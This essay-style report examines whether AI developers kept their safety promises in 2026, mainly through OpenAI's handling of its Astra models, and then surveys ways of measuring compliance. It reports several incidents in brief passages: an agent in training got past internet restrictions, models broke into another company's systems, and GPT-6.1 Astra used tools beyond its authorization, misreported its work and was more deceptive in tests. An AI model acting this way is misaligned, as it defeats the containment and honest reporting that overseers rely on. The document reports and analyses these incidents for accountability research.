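| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |

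Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. It can teach a model to work on its own for long periods, and also to cheat.

OpenAI clearly invoked a written rule only in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements and continued other work on Astra.

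This was probably within the rule, because OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and because the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate standards, which it can do by writing them down. OpenAI began to list stricter controls on the same day it announced the problem. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and eleven days later the company said it had defined stronger security requirements and "started implementing" them. If a company can satisfy a promise to halt by drafting a standard and continuing the work that meets it, the promise is much weaker than most readers would have assumed.

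OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no amount. A company has an interest in advertising its sacrifices, but delaying its own largest training run is a substantial sacrifice to make for publicity.

On the third test, OpenAI would probably have done most of what it did without a framework. Its models had just broken into another company's systems, which gave it good reason to secure its laboratory, and the two-week pause followed that incident. The best evidence that the framework had a separate effect comes from how OpenAI treated Astra. After the break-in, the company set up a system to monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Once it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it also required monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, and it reserved its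 strictest security controls for Astra and other work related to hacking. The threshold therefore seems to have determined which model got the heaviest restrictions, and when.

The framework did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that businesses got access first to fix vulnerabilities.

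OpenAI justified the release by saying that the safeguards had improved. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI made the measurements itself and used them to decide that it had met its own standard.

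OpenAI is now changing that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI says it wants to cover training more fully, so the new rules may well be stricter. But it began the rewrite when the existing rules first became hard to keep, as Anthropic had done before it.

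The September pause is harder to connect with any published promise. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that an assumption in its safety case had failed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI had introduced safety cases that year as an internal process. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report on the company's later account.

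### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

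People most want a safety promise to make a developer withhold a finished model, so it matters which promise OpenAI was keeping. Its public explanations don't identify one. Jain spoke of a "bar". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet "our safety standards". Neither statement cites a threshold in the Preparedness Framework or the promise OpenAI made at Seoul.

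The framework could have applied, since it requires safeguards against a misaligned model as well as malicious users, and a more deceptive successor to a Critical model might not meet that requirement. But OpenAI has not said this was the reason. It may have held GPT-6.1 Astra to an internal standard stricter than anything it had promised. That would be to its credit, but outsiders can't read such a standard, and the company can relax it without telling anyone.

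The decision was a real setback for OpenAI, which had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex and announced the cancellation on the eve of its developer conference. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The setback was not an enormous one, though, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and Israel National News reports that others were on the way. The company also planned to train the shelved model further and use it for later versions.

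The simplest rival explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was not ready for sale. Business customers would soon have complained about a coding agent that uses tools without permission and misreports what it has done, so a developer with no safety policy might also have withheld it. But the model had improved in some respects, such as "laziness", and software companies often release products with known faults and fix them later. Commercial quality can therefore explain the decision without ruling out the safety explanation. Because the commercial and safety reasons for withholding the model largely coincide, the case provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

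### Incidents, politics and restraint without a promise

OpenAI was under intense political pressure in these months. TechSpot pointed out that the company announced its August slowdown little more than a week after Senator Bernie Sanders warned that the Senate might act against developers that did not slow down. Members of Congress were also preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Representative Lieu's website. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, five days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. When the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI.

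Expected regulation competes less directly with promises than the other explanations do, because a broken promise makes a strict law more likely, and a company may keep its word for fear of one. Existing law can also require what a company has promised. When a company follows a policy written with regulators in mind, such as the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI (2026) published in May, it may be obeying the law more than honouring a pledge. Legal duty explains less when OpenAI follows the parts of its Preparedness Framework that go beyond the law.

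OpenAI also had a reputation to protect as an advocate of caution. In September Altman joined Amodei in calling for slower development, and OpenAI has said it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Releasing a more deceptive model that same month would have made the company look foolish. OpenAI would also lose less by waiting if its rivals actually slowed down.

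Developers have held models back when no published rule seems to have required it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, although the main thresholds in the company's policy concern weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November came after it had dropped the promise to pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access once it had written new tests and added monitoring.

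These cases make it risky to assume that a promise caused a developer's restraint. They suggest that more convincing evidence would be a delay required by a written rule when no incident had just embarrassed the company, rivals were releasing comparable models, and customers wanted the product. Claude Opus 4 comes close, but its safeguards changed and its release went ahead. No delayed or cancelled release that a developer has publicly explained meets all these conditions. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, according to its chair's testimony in the Musk trial, might meet them. Checking this would require the committee's records of which rule it applied and what executives had planned before it intervened.

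## How the gap between words and action is measured

The record of a single release can sometimes show why one company acted, but not how companies generally treat their promises. Compliance studies measure this by scoring many companies against the same list. The resulting percentages and grades are easy to quote but also to misread, because they depend on choices that the headline figure doesn't show.

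### From a promise to a score

A compliance study ideally has four steps. The White House commitment of 2023 to protect unreleased model weights shows how they work:

1. *Write indicators.* The researchers divide the promise into questions they can answer yes or no. Does the company have security practices for its weights? Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders? Does it limit access to staff who need it?
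2. *Collect evidence.* They decide which sources count, which models the promise covers and when the search ends.
3. *Score.* At least two people score each indicator separately, compare their answers and settle the disagreements.
4. *Let the company respond.* The company sees its draft scores and can point to documents that the researchers missed.

A vague promise is hard to score because researchers must first decide what would count as keeping it. In 2023, for example, the companies committed to "empowering" their trust and safety teams. Researchers might require a company to name such a team and give it enough staff or the authority to act. A company that fails this test may have broken its promise, or may only have understood "empowering" differently.

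If researchers don't let developers check their findings before publication, they may record a broken promise when they have only overlooked a document. Stanford researchers and their colleagues let developers contest draft scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

The most thorough study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It covers the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored each company on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. They did not include a round for companies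 to contest their scores.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so 76% agreement means many of the judgements were difficult.

OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13%. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the final version, published in conference proceedings in October 2025. Abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% and 54%. The company scores printed in the results section average 52.5%, but they would average 53.3% if Adobe's score were 50% instead of the listed 36.7%.

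Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two indicators out of three, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored more than two out of three.)

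This result is less alarming than it looks because some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop their own models, and companies have good reason not to disclose security details that could help someone steal their weights. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company's disclosures, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and similar tools, but it overstates what companies did. Many got full marks because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Four of the 30 indicators concern this commitment, so a company could earn 13 percentage points this way, which equals Apple's total score.

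The scores for individual indicators are consistent with the suspicion that companies keep the promises that suit them. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader and more opinionated assessment. Twice a year it asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers, hoping to create reputational pressure to meet higher standards. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how well a company has prepared for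 AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators in a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2:

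| Company | Overall grade | Average score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

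Small differences between these grades mean little. The report's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard gives it a C. OpenAI scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its drop from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect a tiny change.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. One panellist judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The same four companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military use since 2024. Axios put the retreat in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which is the kind of attention the institute wants.

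The finding about pledges is well founded, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. But it concerns what companies promise, and a company can weaken a promise and still behave cautiously. Evidence collection also ended a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's training pauses that summer or the incident that led to them.

### Grading frameworks and tracking their changes

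Other researchers examine only the published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

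The standard was deliberately high, since nuclear safety has had decades to develop. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice among its peers on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median score.

Such grades describe a framework on one date. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how frameworks change and whether companies tell readers about the changes. He collected every public version he could find from 12 developers and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven of them. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the scope of a promise or how firmly the company committed to it. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

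In the eight revisions for which the company had published an account of its changes, the accounts did not specifically describe 252 of 392 material changes (64%). They mentioned 134 of these only in general terms, such as by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive, and did not mention the other 118 (30% of all material changes) at all. The 30% figure is the better measure of what companies left unmentioned. The 64% figure also includes changes whose details a reader could learn only by comparing the texts.

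Google DeepMind previously defined a threshold for AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The new definition refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The 75% excludes 173 commitments that companies added, and with those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. A new commitment may matter less than the one it accompanies, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

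The study has one author, and no other person checked the coding. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in part. Anthropic, which makes those models, is one of the companies in the study. But Zhu has published the texts and codes, so others can repeat the work with human coders. His main conclusion is modest enough to hold despite some coding errors, since even the lower figure means companies failed to mention almost a third of the changes.

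### Disclosure, weights and graders

The simplest objection to compliance scores is that they measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company that did all 30 things on Wang's list but published evidence of only 20 would score 67%, the same as a company that did only 20 and published evidence of all of them. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and the study cannot show which kind of company either of them is. The White House text required public reports under only one of its eight commitments, so a company can fulfill the other seven and still score poorly.

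The error can also favour the company. Wang's team gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues likewise gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

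Equal weighting can also hide serious failures. Wang's study weights its 30 indicators equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23% of the score, and the security of model weights, with three, makes up 10%. A company that did nothing to protect its model weights could still score 90%, although the theft of one very capable model might do more harm than many incomplete reports. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by letting experts choose their own weightings, but that makes its grades harder to reproduce.

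The graders also have views of their own. The institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. One panellist, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Another, Russell, said in comments published with the index that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". The published frameworks do not go that far. OpenAI's still requires stronger safeguards than those of the rival it is reacting to. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

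All of this is public, and people qualified to grade it will usually have opinions about it. Knowing how far the graders agree would help, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the panel gave an A and half gave an F. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points to a better approach in V-Dem, a project that rates democracies using many expert raters and a statistical model that estimates how much they disagree.

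Different measures also produce different rankings. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index, but Meta is slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, in the study by Stelling and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the index also covers research and testing, while the study covers only the contents of each company's framework. Neither result shows whether Meta keeps its promises.

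### Would they have acted anyway?

Even if companies kept every promise, they might have acted the same way without promising. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that already test their models have the least to lose by promising to. This selection problem is clear in the Wang study, where the seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments simply fitted the first group's business practices better. They had no scores from before the promises and none for companies that never signed, so their 53% figure doesn't measure the effect of the commitments.

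Scholars of international law have argued about the same problem for decades. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement bars members from restricting payments for things such as imports, but each government chooses when to accept this obligation. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not. Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF encouraged countries to accept the obligation only when they seemed able to comply. When she corrected for this, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing countries that had accepted the obligation with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect.

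Even with decades of data on more than a hundred countries, the answer depended on how researchers chose the comparison. In a larger review, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 best. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to make treaties in other areas more effective.

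The chemical industry offers a closer parallel to AI. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members had to take part, but at first they faced no outside checks or explicit penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

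King and Lenox could measure members against non-members because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

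This is the reverse of the selection that Wang's team suspected. A firm with a poor record has more to gain from a programme's good reputation, and without penalties it can benefit while doing little. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 using a method designed to correct for selection. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. The effect was probably indirect, as membership may have reduced the pressure on firms to clean up.

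Another source of bias is that companies tend to stop talking about promises they are failing to keep. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined the outcomes for all 1,041 firms in its data with an emissions target due in 2020. It found that 88 firms (8%) had missed their targets and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on them, which leaves about 61% that met them. Counting only the reported outcomes would have given a success rate of 88%.

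The study also found that firms received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets, and that those that missed them suffered no significant loss in share price, press coverage or ratings. In the earlier model of promises, this means that B was positive and pA was close to zero, so an insincere promise benefits the firm that makes it. The study does not show whether the targets reduced emissions, since firms may have chosen targets they expected to meet anyway.

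### Designs that AI researchers could copy

The climate researchers' list is the easiest method to copy. Someone could record every AI promise that has a date or a number, then later mark each one as kept, broken, withdrawn or no longer mentioned. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025 would be a good first entry. By late 2025, Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one and six that had promised to but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026.

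The same list gives a rough estimate of the promise's effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot explain those. Nine of the other 15 companies on the list published frameworks after the summit, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, published none. This is some of the best evidence that a joint commitment changed what companies did, but it only covers whether they published a document, and two Chinese companies are a very small comparison group. Upcoming European regulation may also have prompted some of the nine to publish.

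A more rigorous design compares how much signatories and non-signatories change over the same period. In an invented example, signatories published a safety report on release day for 40% of their models before a promise and 70% after it, while non-signatories went from 30% to 50%. Signatories improved by 30 percentage points, but non-signatories improved by 20 without promising anything, so the promise accounts for at most about 10. This calculation works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the promise. It also fails if the signatories' improvement leads non-signatories to improve, as might happen when customers begin to expect reports from everyone.

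For such comparisons, researchers need the same information about both groups, which the chemical studies got from mandatory emissions reports. California's SB 53 could provide similar data on AI developers, because it now requires safety information from them whether or not they have signed any commitments. Zhu proposes that the law also require developers to list each material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would make promises much easier to track, and a developer could meet most of the requirement by publishing a marked-up copy, as Anthropic already does for most revisions.

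The six companies that signed the 2026 Accord have until 31 December to engage an outside auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, are a natural comparison group. Researchers could record now, before the deadline, which of the eight companies already have outside auditors, what those auditors may see and whether they can publish, and then check again in a year. Eight companies are too few for reliable statistics, but the record would at least prevent a signatory from presenting an existing arrangement as a result of the Accord.
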